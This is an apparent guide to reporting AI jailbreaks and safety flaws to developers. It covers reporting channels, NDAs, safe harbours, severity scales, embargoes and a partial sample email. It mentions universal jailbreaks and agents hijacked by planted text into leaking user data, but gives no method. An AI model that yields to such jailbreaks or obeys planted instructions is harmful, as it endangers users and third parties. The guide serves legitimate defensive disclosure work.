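# How to write a responsible-disclosure email to an AI company: severity, reproduction steps and a 90-day embargo

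## What a disclosure report to an AI developer is for

A disclosure report is a private message that tells a company about a dangerous fault in its product. Security researchers have sent such reports to software makers for decades, and the developers of AI products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now receive them too. Researchers, and sometimes ordinary users, send them when they find that a model will help with something it should refuse, such as building a weapon or breaking into someone else's computer. They usually do so by email or web form. The details the developer needs to fix the fault would also help a stranger exploit it.

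The person who opens the email has probably never heard of the sender. A good report gives them everything they need to confirm that the fault exists, judge how urgent it is, pass it to the team that can fix it, and learn what the sender will publish and when, without a second email.

A disclosure report should first let the developer confirm the problem, because little else happens until it does. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports about software vulnerabilities, warns in *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* that a thin report may be delayed or rejected. A case from June 2026 shows the trouble that weak evidence can cause. The US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released three days earlier, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its protections. Anthropic cut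 off every user. It said in a statement that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the source. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says later tests showed that several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a written report with steps its staff could run on the first day would probably have settled the question sooner, whichever way it came out.

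How urgent a report is often depends on facts that only the sender knows. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and drew on consultations with 49 experts, including staff who receive such reports at AI developers. Recipients said that, to rank a report, it is critical to know whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to. Of the forms compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question, so anyone writing to another company should provide the information without being asked.

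Getting a report to the right team can be hard. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that they have had to approach personal contacts at developers to get attention for a finding, even though both work in AI safety research and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a serious finding to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. A subject line that names the product and the kind of harm doesn't guarantee a response, but it helps whoever opens the email forward it to the right team.

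### The basic terms

A *flaw* is any behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or usage policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone. A homework helper for children that recommends a betting site has a flaw even if no child has placed a bet. Longpre and colleagues use the word similarly and reserve "incident" for events that have already caused harm.

A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. For example, a bank's chatbot may decline to write a fake payslip because its developer trained it to refuse. The request may also be blocked by a classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests and answers much as a spam filter screens email. Developers often combine safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers and safety training along with access controls and monitoring after the fact.

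A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as a wording a customer finds that produces the fake payslip after all. A *universal jailbreak* works across many different harmful requests, so the same wording also produces a forged prescription and a convincing letter from a fake landlord. Anthropic treats narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity and universal ones as the most concerning kind. A reporter who has tested a jailbreak on only one request has no grounds yet for calling it universal.

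*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the developer about a finding first and agreeing with it on when and what to publish. The *embargo* is the period in which the reporter keeps the finding from the public so that the developer can fix the problem. *Triage* is the recipient's first sorting of reports by validity, urgency and responsible team.

Many people call the same practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* argues against the phrase because each side defines "responsible" to suit itself. Companies call it irresponsible to publish before a fix exists, and researchers call it irresponsible to fix things slowly. The word can read as an accusation in an email, so a reporter does better to leave it out and propose dates.

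### Coordinated disclosure in software

In software, the disclosure sequence is fairly settled. A researcher reports the fault privately, and the company checks it, ranks it against its other work and prepares a fix. The company, the researcher or both then publish, and customers install the fix. A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to every affected company and helps settle publication. CERT/CC says it has coordinated such cases since it began in 1988. Its *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* suggests involving a coordinator when, for example, a company has not replied for about two weeks or the fault affects several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that under the older norms the embargo lasted a few months, and researchers could still warn other affected parties in private. A request for a 90-day embargo follows those norms.

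AI developers have borrowed from this system piecemeal. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an early statement, proposed a process for developers to disclose risks and remedies to each other, but it did not cover reports from the public. More recently, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote principles for programmes that accept reports of bypassed safeguards. The trade magazine Professional Security reports that they started from the centre's existing toolkit for software. The borrowing makes sense, but models differ from ordinary software in ways that change what the email has to contain.

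### What changes when the product is a model

Most chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the same request may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, whereas a broken login page usually fails for everyone who follows the same steps. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that a report about a model therefore has to meet a statistical standard, and uses a spam filter as an example. Everyone expects the filter to miss some junk, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker, but a report of an easy way around the filter is very useful. Anthropic applied a similar rule in its 2024 programme for outside testers. It would not accept a case in which a model gave out credit card information once and never again, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Cattell and colleagues also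 allow that some failures are unacceptable even once. Reporters account for variation in the reproduction steps by giving the number of attempts, the number that succeeded, and the result of a control run (the same requests without the reported method).

The product may also change between the discovery and the check. Most people use a hosted model, which the developer runs on its own computers and can change at any time. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often cannot see which version they have, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers on Fable 5 may change in response to feedback. If a triager runs the steps two weeks after the email and gets a refusal, she cannot tell from that alone whether the reporter made a mistake or a colleague has already fixed the problem.

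So the email needs a block of system details with the date and time of each test. It can also include what developers told Longpre and colleagues they need: the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location, which matters for local law. The access channel is easy to overlook, but people may use the same Claude model on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor, and it may run in different modes. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

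Programmers can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out a patch, but a model has no such lines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic. The developer may have to retrain the model or put a new classifier in front of it. Anthropic chose a classifier for the Fable 5 jailbreak. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding work. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

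Experts disagree about how long such work takes. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term effort across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but it was under a government order, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would handle an ordinary email. A reporter who sets the embargo by writing "I will publish once you have fixed this" leaves "fixed" undefined, and that is the word most open to dispute. It is safer to name a date and offer to repeat the tests after the change, a task that CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* already assigns to reporters in software cases.

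The evidence in a report can itself be dangerous. People who report software flaws routinely attach proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates the fault. That code can also do damage, but it becomes much less useful once users have installed the patch. Working instructions for a chemical weapon remain useful after the developer has repaired the model that wrote them, and they can leak from any inbox that holds a copy. With sexual images of children, real or synthetic, possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. Their own tool starts with a question about such material and directs the user to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a submission. The description of the harm therefore has to convince the reader without including the harmful answer, and for child abuse material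 the reporter should attach nothing.

Finally, a method that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models. In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that affected various companies' chatbots. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks in leading models "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". "Universal" can mean that a jailbreak works on many kinds of request or on many companies' models. Neither implies the other, so the email should report separately which requests and which models the jailbreak works on.

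Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the reporter has to tell each one. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta would receive every report tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. Until such routing is common, the reporter should list in the email which other products showed the flaw, which remain untested, and who else they have told. The list should go next to the publication plans, because a developer that agrees to a 90-day embargo will want to know if a competitor has agreed to only 30 days.

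### Security bugs and safety flaws

Before writing the report, the reporter has to work out whether the problem is an ordinary security bug or a model safety flaw, because companies handle the two separately. A security bug gives an attacker something that belongs to the company or to other users, such as chat records or access to an account through a broken login. A model safety flaw lies in what the model produces for the person using it. The standard definition of a software vulnerability, which Cattell and colleagues quote from the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that writes a fake payslip has leaked no data, damaged no system and stayed online, so the flaw falls outside that definition and a security team may close the report as invalid.

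The written policies make the same distinction. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which governs security reports, excludes problems with the content of prompts and responses and gives a separate address for jailbreaks and other safety issues. Anthropic's paid jailbreak programme refers people who find ordinary web vulnerabilities to the security policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

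Whether a finding is a security bug depends on what the attacker obtains, not on whether the attack began with a typed prompt. CERT/CC lists a fault in PandasAI, a tool for querying data in plain language, in which a prompt could let an outsider run code on the machine. That is a security bug even though the attack goes through a language model. Google makes a similar distinction. Longpre and colleagues report that three of the four categories of prompt attack Google defines fall within its security programme, while content violations go to separate channels. If a finding involves both kinds of problem, such as a jailbreak that also exposes another customer's files, the reporter should say so in the opening lines so that whichever team reads the email first knows to call the other.

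## Choosing where to send the report

Once the reporter knows whether the finding is a security bug or a model safety flaw, the next step is to find the channel that accepts that kind of report and read its terms before writing or submitting anything. Some programmes for the most serious jailbreaks admit only people who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from sharing findings without the company's consent. A reporter who signs without reading the terms may give up the right to publish after 90 days, or to publish at all.

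### Finding the channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found no public way to report a vulnerability at 36% of them. Among companies that make the models, only 8% lacked one. It is harder to find somewhere to report a jailbreak, since only eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks in their policies and only three of those treated them as eligible. These figures cover policies up to August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both opened new reporting routes since.

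A reporter can look for a contact the way Piao and colleagues did. They checked each company's website and its security.txt, a small file that lists security contacts and sits in a standard place on the site. They also checked bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and ran web searches. OpenAI's file lists a Bugcrowd page, the address disclosure@openai.com and a key for encrypting email. Anthropic's lists a HackerOne form. Both lead to security teams, so someone with a jailbreak to report has to look for another contact.

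Old links can send a report to the wrong place. Anthropic has closed an earlier disclosure programme on HackerOne and now sends people to its bug bounty. It also gives two different addresses for reporting jailbreaks. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists usersafety@anthropic.com, but the bounty rules of May 2026 list modelbugbounty@anthropic.com. I don't know which inbox gets more attention, and a reporter won't either, so it makes sense to write to the newer address and copy the older one.

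A company may accept an AI finding even if its policy never mentions AI. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI when Piao and colleagues read it, but the company had already patched a flaw that let an attacker's text make its coding agent run arbitrary code. Companies were also much more willing to accept AI flaws that they defined by the security property at stake, such as one customer reading another's data, and put 91% of those in scope. This is another reason to state any real security consequence in the opening lines, but presenting a jailbreak as a data leak will get the report closed.

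### The routes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic separates jailbreaks by the kind of harm. For biology, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers accepted applicants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful questions. People outside the programme can report universal jailbreaks on biological threats through a form linked from *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Anthropic mentions neither payment nor an NDA on that page.

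Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is open to everyone, pays nothing and requires no NDA. Jailbreak reports should go there rather than to cyber-safeguards@anthropic.com, which Anthropic gave in the same announcement as the address for comments on its safeguards and draft severity scale.

OpenAI offers fewer opportunities to report jailbreaks. In March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful problems that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). A typical case involves an agent, a model that acts for the user in a browser or other software. The agent reads text planted by an attacker, then leaks the user's private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI's staff may move a report between the safety and security bounties, so choosing the wrong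 one is only a minor problem.

Neither bounty accepts ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain kinds, such as biological content in GPT-5, and invites researchers to apply when one opens. Between campaigns, it isn't clear where to send a jailbreak report. In its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) encourages people to report safety issues through "dedicated channels" but doesn't name any. One possibility is its form for reporting content, which Longpre and colleagues included in their comparison. OpenAI also says it may reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. It isn't clear whether this covers jailbreaks, but suggesting a specific fix improves the reporter's chances.

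In the table below, "ask" marks a point that the published descriptions of the route don't settle.

| Route and date of description | In scope | Who may submit | NDA | Promised reply | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security bounty on HackerOne (May 2026) | Faults in code and infrastructure; no jailbreaks | Anyone not under US sanctions | No, but publication needs written confirmation | Within 3 business days | Yes, for research that follows the rules |
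| Anthropic safety addresses (February 2025, May 2026) | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Anyone | None mentioned | Ask | Doubtful |
| Anthropic public form (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | Ask | Ask |
| Anthropic invited safety bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on a set of biological questions | Accepted applicants | Yes, even after a fix | Ask | Ask |
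| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Ask | Ask |
| OpenAI security reports, by Bugcrowd or disclosure@openai.com (November 2025) | Security bugs; no jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned, but details stay private until a fix | Aims for 3 business days | Ask |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Researchers who apply | Ask | Ask | Ask |
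| OpenAI biology bounties (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) | Biological jailbreaks of chosen models | Accepted applicants | Yes, on all findings | Ask | Ask |

OpenAI also has a route for reporting security incidents. It accepts encrypted reports but requires people to share the information unconditionally, so it is a poor choice for a report with a proposed embargo.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

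These four companies all run security programmes, but a person with a jailbreak will find less to work with.

| Company | What its programme takes | Where that leaves a jailbreak | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Security bugs and most kinds of prompt attack | Feedback button or legal complaint form inside the product | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| Microsoft | AI flaws, which it grades on a separate severity table | Ask before submitting | Piao and colleagues, policies to August 2025 |
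| Meta | Conventional security bugs and some AI flaws | Out of scope | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security bugs | safety@x.ai | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026 |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's two in-product routes. The first is a thumbs-down on an answer, with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe". Google doesn't acknowledge the report or let the user track it. The second is a form for explaining why an answer broke the law in the user's country, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Both routes are designed for reporting a single bad answer, so a reporter has nowhere to explain a method that produces hundreds of them.

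Microsoft is the least clear case of the four. Piao and colleagues count it among the companies that most actively support AI reports, and they recorded more AI-related policy changes at Microsoft than at any other company, mostly to its rewards. That is encouraging for someone reporting an AI security bug, but it doesn't establish that Microsoft will accept a jailbreak whose only result is harmful text.

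### What an NDA costs the reporter

Anthropic's NDA for its biology bounty lets participants say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's biology bounty has similar terms, which cover every prompt, answer, finding and communication. A 90-day embargo is incompatible with either contract, because the confidentiality duty has no end date.

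In return, participants may be paid, and their reports go to a team that expects them. Anthropic also gives them free access to a copy of its latest protected model for authorised testing, which removes much of the legal doubt. That may be a fair exchange for someone who mainly wants the flaw fixed and has no plans to publish.

Signing one of these NDAs is a bad choice for someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the NDAs don't clearly permit a participant to tell a second company. Before signing, the reporter should either tell the other companies or get a written exception. They should also ask whether the NDA would cover a jailbreak they found before they joined.

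Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and write that a researcher outside these bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That is too strong for biological findings at Anthropic, which can go through the public form. Their complaint is more accurate for chemical and nuclear findings, which fall outside the form's stated scope and would have to go to Anthropic's general safety addresses.

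### Why a safe harbour may not cover jailbreak testing

A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research done under its rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the other policies. But most companies wrote these promises for people who look for security bugs. Someone who tests jailbreaks logs in to their own account and asks the model for things that the usage policy forbids, without breaking into anything.

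Anthropic's policy leaves it unclear whether jailbreak testing is legally protected. Anthropic promises to take no legal action over research done "in accordance with this Policy", but it lists adversarial testing of its models among the policy's exclusions. A few lines later, it welcomes reports of jailbreaks. A reporter could argue that this extends the promise to jailbreak testing, but Anthropic could answer that it invited only the report. Since Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith and within the policy, it would be unwise to rely on the reporter's reading.

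Approval for security work doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for access with adjusted cyber safeguards, but its usage policy still applies in full to those it approves.

Even when a safe harbour clearly applies, it binds only the company that gave it, so it doesn't protect the reporter from a prosecutor or from another company whose product runs the same model. A company that promises not to sue may still close the reporter's account. Anthropic withdraws its protection from anyone who attaches conditions or threats to a disclosure, so the reporter should present the 90 days as a proposal, never as a condition for sharing the details.

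The way to remove the doubt is to ask in writing before testing. Anthropic invites such questions at disclosure@anthropic.com, and OpenAI takes questions about its guidelines at disclosure@openai.com. The message should name the model and the area of harm and leave out any method. For example:

> I would like to test whether [model] gives harmful help with [area] despite its safeguards. I would use my own account and report the results to you. Before I start, could you please tell me:
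>
> 1. whether your safe harbour covers this testing, and whether you might suspend my account for it;
> 2. whether a report to you would bind me to confidentiality, and for how long;
> 3. whether I may report the same flaw to other affected companies, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or to a government body;
> 4. which address I should use, and when I can expect a reply from a member of staff.

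A researcher who asks a company for permission to test and gets no reply does not have permission. Someone who has already found a dangerous flaw by accident shouldn't wait weeks for an answer, because the flaw stays open in the meantime. They should stop testing, keep their notes, and report what they have through a channel that doesn't require an NDA.

### The companies' reasons

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. Piao and colleagues also quote OpenAI's argument that such problems are not standalone faults it can fix directly, and Meta's that some AI findings can't be reproduced consistently. These are sensible reasons not to pay for each jailbreak. A bounty works best when staff can confirm a fault, fix it and close the case, and handling claims for every trivial jailbreak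 would leave them little time for other work.

They are weaker reasons for not having a proper inbox. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, it endangers people outside the user's session. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Google should probably make an exception for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track harmful content through a dedicated reporting mechanism, though they don't ask companies to treat it as a vulnerability.

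The case for secrecy is stronger for biological and chemical findings. A working prompt could help someone build a weapon before the developer can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, trains its members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Secrecy can still matter after a fix, because the same prompt may work on another company's model. Anthropic also has to protect its list of test questions, which would show an attacker what to ask.

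Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts under NDA, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also alert governments and other affected developers at any time. That seems the better balance. The danger lies in the prompt and the answer. Hiding that a flaw existed, or how long the company took to fix it, protects the company far more than the public.

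### When the company doesn't answer

A report sent to the right address may still get only an automated reply. SpaceXAI's bounty terms list safety@x.ai as the address for model issues. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from that address in October 2025, after he reported a universal jailbreak. He had attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

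Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may lie behind this kind of silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which a victim's lawyers could later use to argue negligence. The theory is plausible, but the reporter can't tell whether a lawyer advised silence or nobody was reading the inbox, and doesn't need to know. They should keep the sent message and the automatic reply, with dates, and write once more. If about two weeks pass without a proper answer, they should involve a coordinator.

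CERT/CC is the obvious choice. It takes reports about any company's systems, and it was one of only three services, of the twelve Longpre and colleagues compared, that let reporters stay anonymous. Its form is for vulnerabilities, so CERT/CC may be less interested in a single chatbot's bad answers than in a jailbreak that works across the industry. Its April 2025 note on two such jailbreaks is a useful precedent to mention.

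### Reporting one flaw to several companies

When a flaw affects several companies, Anthropic asks people to send each one a separate report and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. But outsiders can't see whether a given finding has been shared, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name SpaceXAI among the members.

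A flaw in a product built on another company's model also needs two reports. If a travel company's chatbot runs on a model from OpenAI, the travel company can change its instructions and filters but can't retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports or tell people whose model they use. Until companies do so reliably, the reporter should write to both the product company and the model's maker, if the reporter can find out who that is.

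*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. It presents FLARE-AI, a free online tool that turns one set of answers into a report for every affected party. The reporter answers a few sorting questions and fills in at least six fields. The tool then suggests which developers, coordinators and public databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. By default, it doesn't require a name and stores no copy on its servers, where a collection of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for attackers.

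When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it could prepare reports for all of these recipients but deliver them to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. For the rest, it listed the recipients and produced a file that the reporter had to download and send. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the tool as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues did not specifically promise this in their launch post. Anyone using the tool should check which deliveries now work and treat a report as delivered only when the recipient confirms it.

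FLARE-AI's list of suggested recipients can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive, so a reporter who plans to offer an embargo should remove those before sending. For a dangerous jailbreak, it is safer to use FLARE-AI to prepare the report and find the recipients, then send each company its own copy through the channel it has chosen for that kind of finding.

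## The parts of the email, with a complete sample

Reporting forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's form for security bugs, 4 of them required, and 53 on the AI incident form of MITRE, a US non-profit, 15 of them required. They also counted 11 kinds of information covered by OpenAI's form and 19 by MITRE's, so a longer form doesn't necessarily gather much more information. An email has no fields, so the reporter has to decide which facts to include and where to put them.

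### How much detail to include

People who report flaws and the companies that receive the reports want different things from them. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to their 49 experts and asked what was missing or unnecessary. Security researchers warned that a complex form with too many required questions would discourage people from reporting. Developers wanted comprehensive information so they could assess each report and send it to the right team. Both concerns are reasonable, since a demanding form can leave flaws unreported and a report with too little detail can lead to days of follow-up questions while the flaw stays open.

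FLARE-AI has a short set of required fields and a longer set of optional ones. The six required fields are:

- an identifier for the reporter, although contact details are optional
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of harm it could cause
- the date and time

Reproduction steps, figures on how often the flaw appears, session identifiers and publication plans are optional. That suits a member of the public who has seen one alarming answer and has ten minutes to spare. Someone who wants a 90-day embargo should provide more, because the developer will lose part of the 90 days if it has to ask how to reproduce the flaw.

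Anthropic expects more from the start. Its policy on security reports tells people to be ready to provide at least:

- the type and severity of the vulnerability
- a summary
- technical details
- steps to reproduce it
- its web address or other location
- proof, such as scripts, screenshots or screen recordings
- the potential impact on Anthropic's systems, where relevant
- any recommended fixes

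Anthropic also asks about plans to publish. It wrote the list for faults in websites and apps, so the list doesn't mention a model's version or test dates. For jailbreaks, Anthropic asks only for enough detail to replicate the problem. When OpenAI's own staff report flaws in other organisations' software, their reports typically contain similar information: a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, reproduction steps or a working demonstration.

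These lists show what recipients say they want. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether fuller reports lead to faster fixes, and only nine of their experts came from AI developers. Still, recipients are the best available guide to what a report should contain.

A reporter can split the report into an email and an encrypted attachment. The email should fit on one screen, at about 400 words, and contain what a triager needs to judge the report's urgency and forward it. The attachment should contain what an engineer needs to reproduce the flaw, including the method, the exact requests and a log of every attempt. Keeping the method out of the email also makes it safer to forward, since staff may copy it into a ticket or group chat seen by people who have no reason to know the method.

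The reporter needs the company's public key to encrypt the attachment. Only someone with the matching private key can open the encrypted file. If the company lists the key for security reports, as OpenAI does, a reporter writing to a safety team should check that the team can open the file. If the company has no public key, the reporter can send the email without the attachment, since it will still contain enough for triage to begin, and ask for a secure way to deliver the file.

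### What each part is for

Several people may see the subject line before anyone opens the email, so it should give the product, the kind of harm and the proposed publication date. "Urgent security issue" is too vague to distinguish the report from many other messages in the inbox. The subject line should never hint at the attack method, because common forms of email encryption protect the body and attachments but leave the subject readable.

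The summary is for a reader with thirty seconds. Its first sentence states the flaw and the product, its second gives the most important figures, and its third asks for a specific response. The harm should come before any technical detail. Longpre and colleagues moved the impact questions in their form ahead of the detailed description after experts pointed out that questions at the end came too late to guide what people wrote.

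The next part of the email identifies the affected system, with its version, access channel, settings, region and test dates. Settings include any standing instructions to the model, the tools it could use and whether it was in an extended thinking mode. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter used the API or a playground (a web page for trying out models). They also said they want the reporter's country, partly because of their duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

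Session identifiers, the codes a service assigns to a conversation or a single request, also belong here. Staff can use them to find the exchange in their logs even if the model has since changed. Similarly, Anthropic requires participants in its security bounty to add their HackerOne username to the requests they send. A reporter who can't find the identifier or the version should write "unknown" rather than guess, because a wrong version could lead staff to test a different model and conclude that the flaw doesn't exist.

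The next part describes the expected and observed behaviour in one sentence each. The expected behaviour should come from the company's usage policy where possible. Otherwise the triager may think the reporter has stricter views than the company about what a model should answer. Longpre and colleagues changed a label on their form from "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. An email can avoid the same problem by saying that the model's answers appear to break the policy.

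Reporters should be careful about explaining why the model behaved as it did, because academic researchers doubted that an outsider could know whether training data or hidden instructions caused a flaw. Any theory can go in the attachment, marked as a guess.

The reproduction part of the email needs only the counts from the test and the control run. The steps go in the attachment because they reveal the method.

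Under evidence, the reporter describes what each attached file contains and warns if any of it is dangerous to read. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI wanted a description box beside each uploaded file so they wouldn't have to explain the files in the main text. The reporter should also check the evidence personally before sending it. Anthropic reserves the right to close security reports written by AI or produced by automated scanners if they are theoretical or mistaken. Reporters can use a model to help draft the email, but they need to check its claims against their own test log.

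Anthropic's bounty terms also give the company full rights to use any submitted report to address vulnerabilities, including by sharing details with third parties as needed. The reporter should leave out of the attachment anything they wouldn't want the company to pass on, such as a colleague's name or notes on a competitor's product.

The severity fields describe how much harm the flaw could do. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) uses four factors:

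- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find the method

The sample email covers all four and adds the type of harm. The comparison with existing tools is the easiest part to forget, and it may decide whether the company takes the report seriously. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty if they only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. If a reporter writes only "the model gave hacking instructions", the triager can't tell whether the same instructions are just as easy to find.

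The severity part should also say who could be harmed. Experts told Longpre and colleagues that some problems, such as subtle misinformation, look minor for one person but become severe across a whole society. FLARE-AI now has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society. In a cyber case, most of the harm falls on the owners of the attacked systems, who may never have used the model.

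The reporter should suggest a fix if they have one. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems when the report includes clear recommended steps or mitigations. Details of the fix should go in the attachment, since describing which requests to block usually reveals what the jailbreak does. An outsider can't see how the company's safeguards work, so offering to retest after a change may be more useful than confidently proposing a design for a new classifier.

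The part on who else knows should answer three questions from CERT/CC's form: which other organisations the reporter has told, whether anyone is discussing the flaw in public, and whether there is evidence that someone is already exploiting it. The last answer matters most, because evidence of attacks could mean that a routine case needs attention the same day. Coordinators also asked Longpre and colleagues to record how the reporter had contacted each organisation, which would help them avoid duplicate work.

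Anyone who has sent a report through FLARE-AI should say so here. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the tool connects to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate cases. CERT/CC's staff review the reports and, if they think it necessary, arrange disclosure with other affected companies. A call from a coordinator could surprise a developer that believes it is the only recipient.

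The disclosure request gives a calendar date for publication. Most forms don't ask for one, but CERT/CC's asks for both the date and the time zone. The time zone matters if a company in California expects to have until the end of its own working day.

Finally, the email gives the reporter's contact details and public key, so the company can encrypt its reply. CERT/CC also asks whether it may share those details with third parties and whether the reporter wants public credit. Answering both questions in the first email avoids an extra round of messages just before publication. A reporter who wants to remain anonymous can use a separate email account, but they need to check it throughout the embargo.

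### One flaw per report

Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, though its bounty rules allow several when someone has to combine them to show what an attacker could achieve. This makes sense because two unrelated flaws may need different teams and take different amounts of time to fix. If they share a report, the company may close it after fixing the first, and a single publication date may be too late for one flaw and too early for the other.

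It isn't always obvious what counts as one flaw. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and the same approach works for jailbreaks. If one method gets harmful answers to eight kinds of request, it is one broad flaw and should go in one report. Eight emails would hide its breadth and fill the inbox with near-duplicates, a problem that security researchers raised with Longpre and colleagues. Two methods that work differently should normally go in separate reports, even if they produce the same harmful answer.

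### A complete sample

The company, its model and the reporter in this example are invented.

> To: safety@northmoor.example
>
> Date: Monday 7 December 2026
>
> Subject: Jailbreak of Model X 2.1 (API) for cyberattacks; publication proposed for 8 March 2027
>
> Dear Northmoor safety team,
>
> I have found a jailbreak that makes Model X 2.1 help with cyberattacks, which your usage policy prohibits. It worked in 34 of 50 attempts, and 9 of those answers went beyond what existing sources and tools provide. Please confirm that you can open attachment A, and tell me whether you can agree to publication on 8 March 2027.
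>
> Affected system: Model X 2.1 through your public API, with default settings, from the UK. I tested it from 23 to 27 November 2026. Attachment A gives the time (UTC) and request identifier of every attempt.
>
> Expected behaviour: The model refuses all 10 kinds of cyber task I tested, because your policy prohibits them.
>
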